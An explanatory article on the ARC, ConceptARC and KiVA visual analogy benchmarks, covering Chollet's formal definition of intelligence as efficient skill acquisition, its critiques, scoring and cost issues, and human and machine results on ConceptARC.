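# ARC, ConceptARC and KiVA: visual analogy benchmarks as tests of skill acquisition

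## What these tests ask of a solver

ARC, ConceptARC and KiVA are tests of visual analogy. The solver, human or machine, sees one or more pictures of something before and after a change, then has to work out what the same change would do to something new. AI researchers use such tests to find out whether a system can learn an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. People are good at this, and although machines were bad at it for decades, their scores have recently improved a lot.

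Chollet (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Its 1,000 hand-made puzzles on small coloured grids are intended to measure how efficiently a solver learns unfamiliar rules. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) kept the grids but wrote 160 new puzzles, grouped around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside", so that a solver would have to handle the same idea in many settings. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pictures of toys and household objects that change colour, size, number or orientation, because three-year-olds can already solve analogies of that sort.

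Yiu and colleagues define a visual analogy as "an abstract rule inferred from one image and applied to another", so solving one takes both inference and application. Someone who takes a shrunken wool sweater out of the washing machine and concludes that washing shrinks wool has inferred a rule, and they apply it by keeping their wool coat out of the machine. A solver can infer the rule but fail to apply it, so KiVA tests the two steps separately. The solver says what changed (size, for instance), then how it changed (it got smaller), and then picks the picture in which a new object undergoes the same change, a step called visual extrapolation.

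Each puzzle in ARC and ConceptARC, called a *task*, contains a few *demonstrations* (3.3 on average in ARC), which are before-and-after pairs of grids that share a rule. It also contains one or more *test inputs*, new grids to which the solver must apply that rule. Only applying the rule counts towards the score. The solver must create the answer grid from scratch, including choosing its size, and get every cell right.

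### A puzzle with more than one rule

Here is an invented task, simpler than most in ARC. Each grid starts with three grey bars side by side. In one demonstration, the bars are 5, 3 and 2 cells tall from left to right, and the 5-cell bar turns red in the output. In the other, they are 4, 1 and 3 cells tall, and the 4-cell bar turns red.

At least three rules fit both examples equally well. The most obvious is that the tallest bar turns red. The tallest bar is also the leftmost in both examples, so the rule could be that the leftmost bar turns red. A clumsier rule, that every bar of four or more cells turns red, also fits.

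| Bars, left to right | Tallest turns red | Leftmost turns red | Four cells or more turns red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 (demonstration) | the 5 | the 5 | the 5 |
| 4, 1, 3 (demonstration) | the 4 | the 4 | the 4 |
| 2, 5, 3 (test input) | the 5 | the 2 | the 5 |
| 6, 2, 4 (test input) | the 6 | the 6 | the 6 and the 4 |

Suppose the designer had "tallest" in mind. Then "tallest" is the *intended rule* and "leftmost" is an *unintended* one. On the test input 2, 5, 3, a solver using "leftmost" paints the wrong bar. On 6, 2, 4, both rules paint the 6, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the solver used. The four-cell rule gives the right answer on 2, 5, 3 but the wrong one on 6, 2, 4, so neither input rules out both unintended rules.

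More test inputs make it less likely that a solver will pass with the wrong rule. Suppose the task is to paint the tallest of three bars, and the designer shuffles the bars at random. A solver who always paints the leftmost bar will get one test input right a third of the time, three in a row one time in 27, and ten in a row about one time in 59,000. ConceptARC has three test inputs per task. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which presents a larger set of machine-generated tasks in the same style, increases the number to ten for this reason. But if the designer always puts the tallest bar on the left, even a hundred test inputs will not reveal that the solver is using the wrong rule.

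The demonstrations in real tasks can also fit more than one rule. In one ARC task, every demonstration is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell per row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of the row. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compares two projects that wrote programs to generate new examples of this task. One used only three-by-three grids. The other allowed wider grids, divided each row into three regions, and chose the colour according to which region contained the cell that differed from the rest. Both versions fit every demonstration, although a solver would have little reason to think of the wider one. Generated tasks can also contain outright mistakes. Mondorf and colleagues checked theirs by hand and repaired the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations.

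Such puzzles are usually solvable because the designer and the solver share a sense of which rules are natural. ARC assumes that solvers have what psychologists call *core knowledge*, the basic notions of objects, number, geometry and goals that humans seem to have from infancy. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that ARC also relies on solvers preferring simple combinations of those notions over complicated ones when both fit the demonstrations. This preference rules out the four-cell rule fairly quickly, but it doesn't help a solver choose between "tallest" and "leftmost".

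### Counting right answers

Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, partly because a task might be slightly ambiguous and partly because people make mistakes when they fill in grids. Most later work allows one attempt (*pass@1*) or two (*pass@2*). Under *pass@2*, a task counts as solved if either attempt is right.

On the bars 2, 5, 3, a solver who cannot decide between "tallest" and "leftmost" must guess under pass@1, but under pass@2 it can submit both answers and get full credit. The second attempt is partly meant for such cases. According to the launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1), some tasks have "explicit ambiguity and require two guesses to disambiguate" (quoted in the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*). ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, also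 allowed two attempts when it tested the new puzzles on people, and at least two people solved each evaluation task within that limit. However, a pass@2 score does not distinguish a solver who saw a real ambiguity from one who was simply unsure.

The number of attempts allowed can change a score substantially. If a solver gets 60% of tasks right on one attempt, and its second attempt is independent of its first, its pass@2 is 84%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a solver tends to repeat its own mistakes. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed human participants three guesses on ConceptARC, and they averaged about 91%. When Beger and colleagues counted only first guesses in data from the same study, the figure was 73%. Presumably the two extra guesses explain most of that gap.

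Output accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right, also depends on whether test inputs or tasks are counted. ConceptARC counted test inputs, while Chollet counted tasks and gave credit for a task only if the solver got all of its test inputs right. In our example, someone who paints the leftmost bar would score 50% by test inputs and 0% by tasks.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

A one-line program that turns the tallest bar red has the skill the bar puzzle requires, but the person who wrote the program worked out the rule.

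Chollet objected that most AI tests before 2019 measured skill at particular tasks, which is poor evidence of a machine's ability to learn new ones. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. A machine may play well only because a programmer built in the knowledge or because it trained on an enormous number of games. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could play any video game, but it would have learned almost nothing that carries over to another. Chollet therefore wanted to measure skill acquisition, and the theory behind ARC formally defines intelligence in those terms.

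In this literature, *skill acquisition* means inferring each new task's rule from a few demonstrations. It does not include the model's earlier training. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may need to infer very little to solve a new one.

Beger and colleagues make a different distinction, taken from cognitive science. *Performance* is what a subject visibly does, such as its score on a test, and *competence* is the underlying ability that the test is supposed to reveal. In the example of the bars, performance can overstate or understate competence. A solver who paints the leftmost bar gets 6, 2, 4 right without having grasped the intended rule. Another solver may know that the tallest bar turns red but draw it one cell too short, and so get no credit for the answer.

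When a person recognises one instance of a concept, we usually assume they understand others, and we are mostly right. A child who can find the tallest of three bars can probably find the tallest of four trees. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) warn that we make the same assumption about machines, expecting a system that recognises one instance to understand the others as a human would. We have to test models to find out how often they are right for unintended reasons.

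### The older puzzles

Similar puzzles existed long before ARC. In 1967 the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 problems, each with six pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver had to state the difference between the two groups, such as large versus small or three versus four. The answer is a phrase in ordinary language, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, judge the format poorly suited to evaluation by computer.

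Douglas Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles date from the 1980s. In one, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must say what *pqrs* changes to. The most likely answer is *pqrt*, though *pqrd* is defensible if you think the change was "put a *d* at the end". Replacing the last letter with its successor doesn't work for *xyz*, because *z* has no successor. Like the later ARC tasks, these puzzles give very few examples and require the solver to produce the answer unaided. Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program, Copycat, that handled a wide selection of them. But they had built its concepts by hand, and it could not learn new ones.

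Deep-learning researchers' favourite test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. The solver sees a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern from eight candidates. Neural networks need far more examples than the 60 problems in a standard Raven's test, so researchers wrote programs to generate more. One generated set, RAVEN, had 70,000 problems, and networks trained on it eventually exceeded the human average of 84%.

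Hu and colleagues then found how a network could score well on RAVEN without solving the puzzles. RAVEN's generator made each wrong candidate by altering one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, most of the eight candidates are pentagons, most are black and most are large, so a majority vote on each attribute identifies it. A network that saw only the eight candidates, without the array, scored about 90%. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) described this result, concluded that accuracy alone can mislead, and recommended tests that need little or no special training and that make the solver generate its answer.

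Chollet also worried that programmers can read intelligence tests and write programs specifically to solve them. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in the tests, and in Chollet's view it was really Evans who solved them. ARC tries to address all of these problems. Its evaluation tasks are new to the solver and meant to be new to its developers, and some are kept secret. Each task comes with only a handful of demonstrations and no candidate answers to choose from.

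KiVA gives up some of that protection against guessing. Its final step is multiple choice, with three pictures and the option that none of them applies, so a solver who ignores that last option and guesses scores 33% on average. This format lets small children take the same test as adults and models, and a computer can mark it. KiVA was designed in response to a different concern, that Raven's matrices and Bongard problems are too hard for children under six and consist of arbitrary patterns that nobody needs in daily life.

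### The machines that take the tests

Several kinds of machine solver will come up, and they bring very different things to a puzzle. A *hand-written search program* tries combinations of grid operations that its author supplied until one combination reproduces the demonstrations; the winner of the first ARC competition, held in 2020 on the contest website Kaggle, had 142 such operations to choose from. A *language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a large neural network that has learned to predict text, and it receives each grid as rows of numbers. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o3, is a language model with extra training in working through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A *multimodal model* accepts images as well as text, so it can take the bars as a picture. (Many recent models are both reasoning and multimodal.)

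The last kind of solver is a *small network trained from scratch* on grid puzzles, with no text. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes one with 7 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. The pre-trained models that competitors were adapting to ARC a year earlier had between one and seven billion parameters.

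## ARC and the view that intelligence is efficient skill acquisition

Chollet views intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new abilities. The ability to solve a puzzle is, on his view, only a product of intelligence. Suppose one ARC solver starts with 142 grid operations that its programmer wrote in advance, while another works out everything it needs from the demonstrations. Both get the point if they produce the right grid, but Chollet thinks the difference between them matters.

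### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet's complaint about chess programs applies to any task that developers know about in advance. They can give a system almost any level of skill at such a task by adding to its *priors*, the knowledge it has before it starts to learn, or its *experience*, the data it learns from. So if a test fixes the task and limits neither, a high score may reflect little more than the developers' effort and budget.

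A test's tasks therefore have to be new to a system's developers as well as to the system itself. An image classifier can recognise new photographs of cats, but its developers knew it would be shown cats and chose the training data to suit. Chollet calls this local generalisation. He wants to test for broad generalisation, where a system copes with situations its developers could not foresee. One of his examples is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test he takes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

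If intelligence is efficient skill acquisition, test designers should state which priors the test assumes, keep the evaluation tasks away from developers, and limit how much experience a system can bring along. Ideally nobody could practise for the test, so designers should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate fresh data at will. ARC has had the most trouble with this last requirement.

### The formula

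Chollet also states the idea mathematically. A learner, which he calls the intelligent system, writes a *skill program* that does the task. In the puzzle of the three bars, the learner is the person who wrote the one-line program, and that program is the skill program. The *curriculum* is what the learner sees during training, which for an ARC task is the demonstrations. After training, the skill program has to reach a chosen level of success, θ, on new inputs.

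The formula measures information by the length of computer programs, an approach called algorithmic information theory. H(s) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs s. A million zeros have a small H because a short loop prints them, whereas a million random coin flips have an H of about a million bits. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s from the input t. It is close to zero if a very short program can compute s from t, and close to H(s) if having t barely shortens the program.

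Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches level θ on the new inputs, and let TrainSol be the shortest one that does as well as possible in training. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a fraction of H(Sol):

- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol). If you already had the simplest program that fits the training data, this is the share of the solution you would still have to write.
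- Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | learner at the start)] / H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the learner brings with it.
- Experience: E = Σ [H(Sol | learner at step t) − H(Sol | learner at step t, data at step t)] / H(Sol), where the sum runs over the steps of training. At each step, it counts whatever the data offer that the learner does not yet have.

(Chollet's text describes generalisation difficulty as the share that the training solution "explains". The formula gives the share left unexplained, which fits the name better.)

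The complete measure puts the three together:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here ω weights each task by how much we value it. The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the learner to level θ, and p(C) is the probability of C. A task on which the learner never reaches θ contributes nothing. To score well, a learner has to solve many tasks whose training data leave much of the solution undetermined, using little prior knowledge and little data.

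The average also needs a *scope*, the set of tasks we care about. A mathematical result known as the "no free lunch" theorem shows that all learners do equally well when we average over every conceivable problem. Chollet therefore thinks it makes no sense to talk about intelligence without a scope, and he has in mind the kind of task that humans face.

### A worked example

This example uses invented program lengths and the same three-bar task, where the tallest bar turns red but also happens to be the leftmost in both demonstrations. The shortest program for painting the tallest bar takes 100 bits. The shortest program that fits the demonstrations is "paint the leftmost bar", and someone who already had it would need another 40 bits to write the "tallest" program. GD is then 40/100, or 0.4. For simplicity, ω and θ are both 1, and there is only one possible curriculum.

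Three solvers attempt the puzzle. The demonstrations fit "tallest" and "leftmost" equally well, but all three solvers choose "tallest" because they are biased towards rules about height.

The pre-equipped solver has a routine for comparing heights because its programmer expected puzzles about bars. It lacks only 10 bits of the solution, which it gets from the demonstrations. The quick learner knows what an object is but not much else. It lacks 80 bits and learns them all on its first pass through the demonstrations. The slow learner starts with the same knowledge but learns only 20 bits per pass, so it needs four passes. The demonstrations contain 80 bits it lacks on the first pass, then 60, 40 and 20, for a total of 200 bits of experience.

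| Solver | Missing at the start | P | E | P + E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-equipped solver | 10 bits | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Quick learner | 80 bits | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 80 bits | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.18 |

The slow learner does worst, as it should, but the pre-equipped solver ties with the quick learner. This is odd for a theory meant to stop developers from using built-in knowledge to obtain skill. The tie comes from adding P to E. A solver's final knowledge of the rule was either built in or learned from the data, so if the solver wastes no data, the two shares add up to 1 in any mixture.

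Averaging over tasks lowers the pre-equipped solver's score. Suppose the scope contains ten tasks, each with a GD of 0.4, and the pre-equipped solver can do only the one with the bars. Its average falls to 0.04, while a quick learner that solves all ten in the same way stays at 0.40. The penalty for hard-coding therefore depends on a wide scope that the programmer could not anticipate, which is a good reason to give every ARC task a different rule and to hide some of the tasks.

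The formula may also give no credit for solving a puzzle whose demonstrations settle the rule, which is what ARC's designers want them to do. If the designer changes the demonstrations so that the tallest bar stands in a different place in each, the simplest program that fits them may well be the intended one, and GD then drops to about zero. One possible answer is that the formula measures program length without assuming any core knowledge. Without a built-in notion of an object or of height, a rule that seems simple to a person could take a long program, and a shorter, unintended program could also fit the demonstrations. A puzzle could then be easy for people and still have a high GD. Chollet did not calculate GD for any ARC task, so we don't know how often this happens.

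### How Chollet built the puzzles

Chollet split the 1,000 tasks into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that stayed hidden. The training tasks are easier than the rest and are meant to show the format and expose a solver to all the core knowledge it will need. The organisers now treat the hidden tasks as two sets of 100. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), one set is fully private and is used to test programs that run offline on the organisers' machines. The other is "semi-private" because the organisers have to send its tasks to companies such as OpenAI to test their models, and so cannot rule out a leak.

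Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which could be replaced by any ten distinct symbols. A typical task has one test input. Each task has its own rule, so learning one rule should help little with the next. Every cell of the answer has to be right. Even a solver that knows the answer is a 10×10 grid has 10^100 ways to fill it in, so guessing has almost no chance of success.

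Most of these choices follow from Chollet's rules for test designers. The small number of demonstrations limits experience within a task, and the hidden tasks keep developers from preparing for specific puzzles. To deal with priors, Chollet tried to use only knowledge that every human has. Demanding no priors at all would be pointless, because a learner without any has no reason to prefer one rule over another. And if a test relied on knowledge that only people have, it would be unfair to machines. Chollet therefore wrote down what the puzzles assume, in four groups based on the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke:

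- Objects. Cells that touch or share a colour can form a single thing. It goes on existing when noise or another object partly covers it, and it can affect other objects by touching them, as when a shape slides until it hits a wall.
- Goals. The grids contain no agents, but it often helps to see the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as finding the shortest way out of a maze.
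- Numbers. The solver may have to count objects, compare or sort them by size, or find the one that occurs most often. The quantities stay below about ten.
- Geometry and topology. This covers lines and rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a shape.

ARC leaves out language, facts about the world and social knowledge. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) points out that Spelke and Katherine Kinzler allow for a possible fifth system of core knowledge, for representing social partners. ARC has no counterpart to this system.

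### What a score leaves out

An ARC score is calculated by counting correct answers, without calculating GD, P or E. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), a paper on what counts as evidence of adaptive reasoning, similarly argues that results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 ultimately depend on whether the output is correct.

Calculating the formal terms would be very hard anyway. Gurevich, a logician, raises two objections in a dialogue with a fictional former student. One is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this, because switching languages changes lengths by at most a fixed amount. But GD is a ratio of lengths, so adding the same amount to both can change it greatly. If a different language made every program in the bars example 1,000 bits longer, GD would rise from 0.4 (40/100) to 0.95 (1,040/1,100). In Gurevich's own example,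 it rises from 0.01 to almost 1.

The student replies that we could agree on one language with very little built in. Gurevich accepts this in principle but raises the other objection, that H is uncomputable. No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every string, or even guarantee to come within some fixed distance of it. We can always get an upper limit by writing a program that produces the string and measuring its length. That doesn't help much with GD, though, because we can't work out a fraction from upper limits on its top and bottom.

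Gurevich also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with this apparatus, and thinks it works better as inspiration than as a foundation. It has inspired at least one solver, CompressARC, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues describe in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). CompressARC is a tiny network that starts untrained on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of it. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks. This suggests that short descriptions are related to finding the right rule, but it doesn't help measure another solver's intelligence.

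I would be a mistake to reject ARC because of these problems, since the puzzles don't depend on the formula.

An informal argument by elimination connects them to the theory. If nobody could prepare for a task, and the solver had only core knowledge and a few demonstrations, then it must have worked out the rule while solving the task.

ARC's design addresses part of this by giving every solver the same demonstrations. But the claim about core knowledge is an assumption that the scoring doesn't check. The pre-equipped solver, the quick learner and the slow learner would all solve the bars puzzle and score 100%.

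The assumption is especially doubtful for language models. Whatever a model learned in training, it learned before seeing the first demonstration, so that knowledge counts as priors in the formula. If we measured from before training instead, it would count as experience. Either way it belongs in the denominator and could be very large, but the score does not include it.

Chollet hoped to limit such preparation by making new puzzles hard to produce. But by 2024, as Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024*, competitors could use 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks and a program that generates endless new examples of the 400 training tasks. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes another generator. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could go further by having a model invent new tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that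 worked. Repeating this can yield millions of tasks, which may cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a hidden one.

The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. It points out that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's standard code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) when the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the model's score depended on that data. Chollet and colleagues say in the 2025 competition report that they cannot measure the effect.

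A well-prepared model still has to find the rule of each hidden task, and picking the right one from a large stock of familiar rules is an achievement. Since skill acquisition means only this step, a high ARC score is decent evidence of it. The score is much weaker evidence of *efficient* skill acquisition as the formula defines it, because we don't know how much of the work the model did beforehand.

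### Cost per task

The score also ignores how much computation a solver uses. So does Chollet's formula, which he deliberately restricted to information. He mentioned computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could add. The blog post *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* highlights his suggestion about computation as important.

Efficiency became a pressing concern once solvers could search through many candidate answers. In the 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues argue that a score must now be attributed to both a method and its compute budget. They estimate that one approach, in which a language model writes and debugs programs, could improve from 42% to about 85% by trying about 100 million programs per task. Solving 100 tasks that way would cost millions of dollars.

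The competition handles this with strict limits. In 2024, an entry had to get through the 100 private tasks in under 12 hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, or about $10 worth of computing. A separate public leaderboard allowed up to $10,000, and ARC Prize began to report costs there. When OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gave the cost per task as an "initial proxy for efficiency". o3 scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024).

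Those costs were hard to establish. ARC Prize initially accepted the cheaper run as within the $10,000 limit. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) later put that run at about $200 per task, or $20,000 for the 100 semi-private tasks, which would have exceeded the limit. It put the more expensive run at $20,000 per task.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots scores against cost per task and leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. Some of its figures are provisional and based on the price of a related model. Reporting costs is still a clear improvement, because a list of scores alone would hide differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

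The survey takes this as support for Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, but cost per task measures a different kind of efficiency from the one in the formula. It includes the price of producing an answer and excludes the cost of training the model. A company could spend heavily on training a model with generated puzzles, and if the model then answered cheaply, it would look very efficient on the chart, even though it might be the pre-equipped solver in Chollet's terms.

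### The weaknesses Chollet admitted

In the original paper, Chollet listed several weaknesses of ARC, including that its 1,000 tasks might be too few and too similar, so that a program could solve many of them by a shortcut. The first competition, in 2020, confirmed this. The best entry solved only 20% of the private tasks, but the entries between them solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. The organisers also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and gave out about 10,000 scores on them. Competitors could learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score and gradually tune their programs to them without seeing any.

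For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tried to choose tasks that resist brute-force search. Reviewers also compared tasks and flagged any two that a single program would probably solve. ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games, treats two games as too similar if one program can play both and is at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This test is rough, but it applies the theory's central idea in practice.

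Chollet also conceded that ARC doesn't measure how much generalisation each task requires, so an easy task counts as much as a hard one. ARC-AGI-2 responded by using the share of people who solved each candidate task as an index of difficulty. It then balanced the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, which makes scores on the different sets easier to compare. But this index measures how hard a task is for people, whereas generalisation difficulty depends on how far the simplest reading of the demonstrations is from the right one.

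A more basic problem was that Chollet had not established whether ARC scores predict anything else. Gurevich put a version of this question to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who replied that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

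The ARC Prize Foundation's best reply is to point to the record of ARC-AGI-1. Ordinary language models did badly on it for years while they improved on other tests, and then reasoning models did well on it shortly before they became useful for programming and other work. The foundation calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark of the time that precisely identified this change. This is some evidence in the test's favor, since it detected a difference that turned out to matter. But it is a single episode, and it tells us little about whether a model with a somewhat higher ARC score is better at learning anything else.

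Chollet's remaining concerns were about the format and the priors. ARC marks each answer only right or wrong, so a near miss scores the same as any other failure, and a solver cannot test a hypothesis by asking for another example. ARC-AGI-3 addresses the second problem by letting the solver act and see what happens. Chollet also acknowledged that the list of core knowledge might be incomplete, or that the puzzles might not capture it well. People learn this knowledge in early childhood, but a new network starts without it, and the only source ARC provides is its 400 training tasks.

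## ConceptARC and the view that understanding means using a concept in many situations

Every ARC task has its own rule, so an ARC score counts separate successes. If a solver solves a puzzle about the inside of a shape, we can't tell from the score whether it could solve another puzzle about insides. Melanie Mitchell, Victor Odouard and Arseny Moskvichev, then colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, think we need to find this out. In their view, a solver understands a concept only if it can use that concept in many different situations.

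### Fences, tariffs and entrance exams

Odouard and Mitchell point out that chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs are all barriers. Someone who understands physical barriers can use the idea to learn how chess pieces move, or to sympathise with a friend who can't get out of debt. Odouard and Mitchell adopt the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's definition of a concept as "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". On this definition, one right answer is weak evidence that the solver has the concept, because the solver may have used a method that works only in that case. Some image classifiers, for instance, recognise animals by the blurry backgrounds in photographs.

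The usual test of a machine-learning system tends to miss such shortcuts. Developers randomly split a set of examples, train the system on one part and test it on the other. Both parts come from the same source, so a shortcut that works in training usually works in the test too. Odouard and Mitchell proposed choosing a concept and writing problems that use it in as many ways as possible, including ways the original source would never produce.

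They first tried this on RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrix puzzles. They trained two neural networks, MRNet and SCL, on 30,000 RAVEN problems and tested them on 10,000 more. They then wrote by hand 210 problems about sameness and 80 about progression. Both networks solved a sameness problem in which the colour stays constant along each row, but failed another in which each picture contains a shape inside a matching shape.

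| Network | RAVEN test problems | Sameness variations | Progression variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Odouard and Mitchell conclude that the networks had a weaker grasp of the two concepts than their RAVEN scores suggested. This is plausible, but they believed people would find the new problems fairly easy and didn't test this, so some of the drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder.

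Odouard and Mitchell also tested the program that came second in the 2020 ARC contest. It had solved one ARC task where the answer is the colour of the topmost stripe, and another where every object moves to a red boundary. They wrote 14 variations on top and bottom, such as extracting the topmost object, and 12 on boundaries. The program solved four of the top and bottom variations and one of the boundary variations. Because the numbers are so small, they present these results only as an illustration of the method. Still, solving the original task clearly did not guarantee that the program could solve variations on it.

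### How ConceptARC varies a concept

ConceptARC does the same thing on a larger scale. Moskvichev and colleagues chose 16 concepts that are central to some of the published ARC tasks, and made ten new tasks for each. With three test inputs per task, that makes 480 test inputs. (Some later papers, including the one by Beger and colleagues, call the test inputs "tasks" and give the total as 480.)

Three of the tasks about sameness show how much a concept group can vary:

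- The grid contains several objects. The output keeps only those that have the same shape.
- The grid contains several lines. The output keeps only those that have the same orientation.
- A grey line divides the grid into two halves. If the halves are identical, the output contains both. If they differ, it contains only the left one.

All three tasks require the solver to notice that things are the same. The things are shapes in the first task, directions in the second, and whole halves of a grid in the third. In the third task, the comparison also determines how much to copy rather than which objects to keep. A program with a built-in operation for keeping matching shapes could solve the first task and still make no progress on the others. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that a solver that gets most or all of such a group right probably has a rich understanding of the concept.

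Moskvichev and colleagues made the ConceptARC tasks by hand because they doubted that a program could invent interesting variations on a concept without already understanding it. Mondorf and colleagues have since generated 1,600 tasks automatically, though from layouts, selection rules and actions they had defined in advance.

ConceptARC's tasks are deliberately easy. Many ARC puzzles are difficult even for people, and a test that nearly every program fails can't show which programs are making progress. Failures on hard puzzles are also difficult to interpret. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ARC task may combine several concepts, whereas a ConceptARC task focuses on one or a few. If a solver fails a puzzle that involves counting, symmetry and containment, any of the three could be the cause, while failure on an easy puzzle about containment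 has fewer possible explanations.

### People, programs and GPT-4 in 2023

Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Most received one test input from each of 17 tasks, in a session of about 45 minutes. Two of the tasks were for practice. The researchers used three others, called "minimal" tasks, to check that people were paying attention. These were the simplest versions of a concept that they could devise.

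The researchers excluded 55 people who gave empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers and 12 who failed at least two minimal tasks. Of the remaining 415 people, typically 8 to 14 attempted each test input. Some filtering was necessary because participants could finish fastest by pretending to fail, but it probably raised the human average a little.

The machine solvers were the two best search programs from the 2020 Kaggle contest and a text-only version of GPT-4. Both people and machines had three attempts at each test input. Later that year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) tested GPT-4 again with a more detailed prompt. The table gives results from both studies, as the percentage of test inputs each solver got right.

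| Concept | People | First-place program | Second-place program | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 90 | 70 | 33 | 23 | 50 |
| Center | 94 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 37 |
| Clean up | 97 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 43 |
| Complete shape | 85 | 47 | 30 | 23 | 47 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 | 37 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 | 20 |
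| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 43 | 3 | 13 |
| Filled and not filled | 96 | 73 | 43 | 17 | 27 |
| Horizontal and vertical | 91 | 43 | 10 | 27 | 33 |
| Inside and outside | 91 | 57 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to boundary | 91 | 37 | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 | 27 |
| Same and different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 17 | 23 |
| Top and bottom 2D (height in the grid) | 95 | 60 | 57 | 23 | 60 |
| Top and bottom 3D (which object overlaps which) | 93 | 50 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
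| Average | 91 | 51 | 28 | 19 | 33 |

People did well on every concept, scoring at least 83%. The best program's average was 40 points below theirs. Still, both programs did much better than on ARC's hidden tasks, where they had scored 21% and 19%. Moskvichev and colleagues think this is because they designed the ConceptARC tasks to be easier. The programmers may also have benefited from studying the published ARC tasks, since ConceptARC's concepts came from those tasks.

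The results support the decision to make the tasks easy. On ARC, the two programs had performed about equally well, but on ConceptARC their scores were 23 points apart.

Moskvichev and colleagues took the programs' patchy results within concept groups as evidence that they couldn't generalise, and so hadn't formed the abstractions that ARC is meant to test. In a sample of wrong answers they examined, some of the people's mistakes were careless slips or signs of giving up, but many were near misses. For example, one task required copying an object into a blue rectangle, and a person did so but deleted the original. The winning program's answer to the same input showed no sign of copying.

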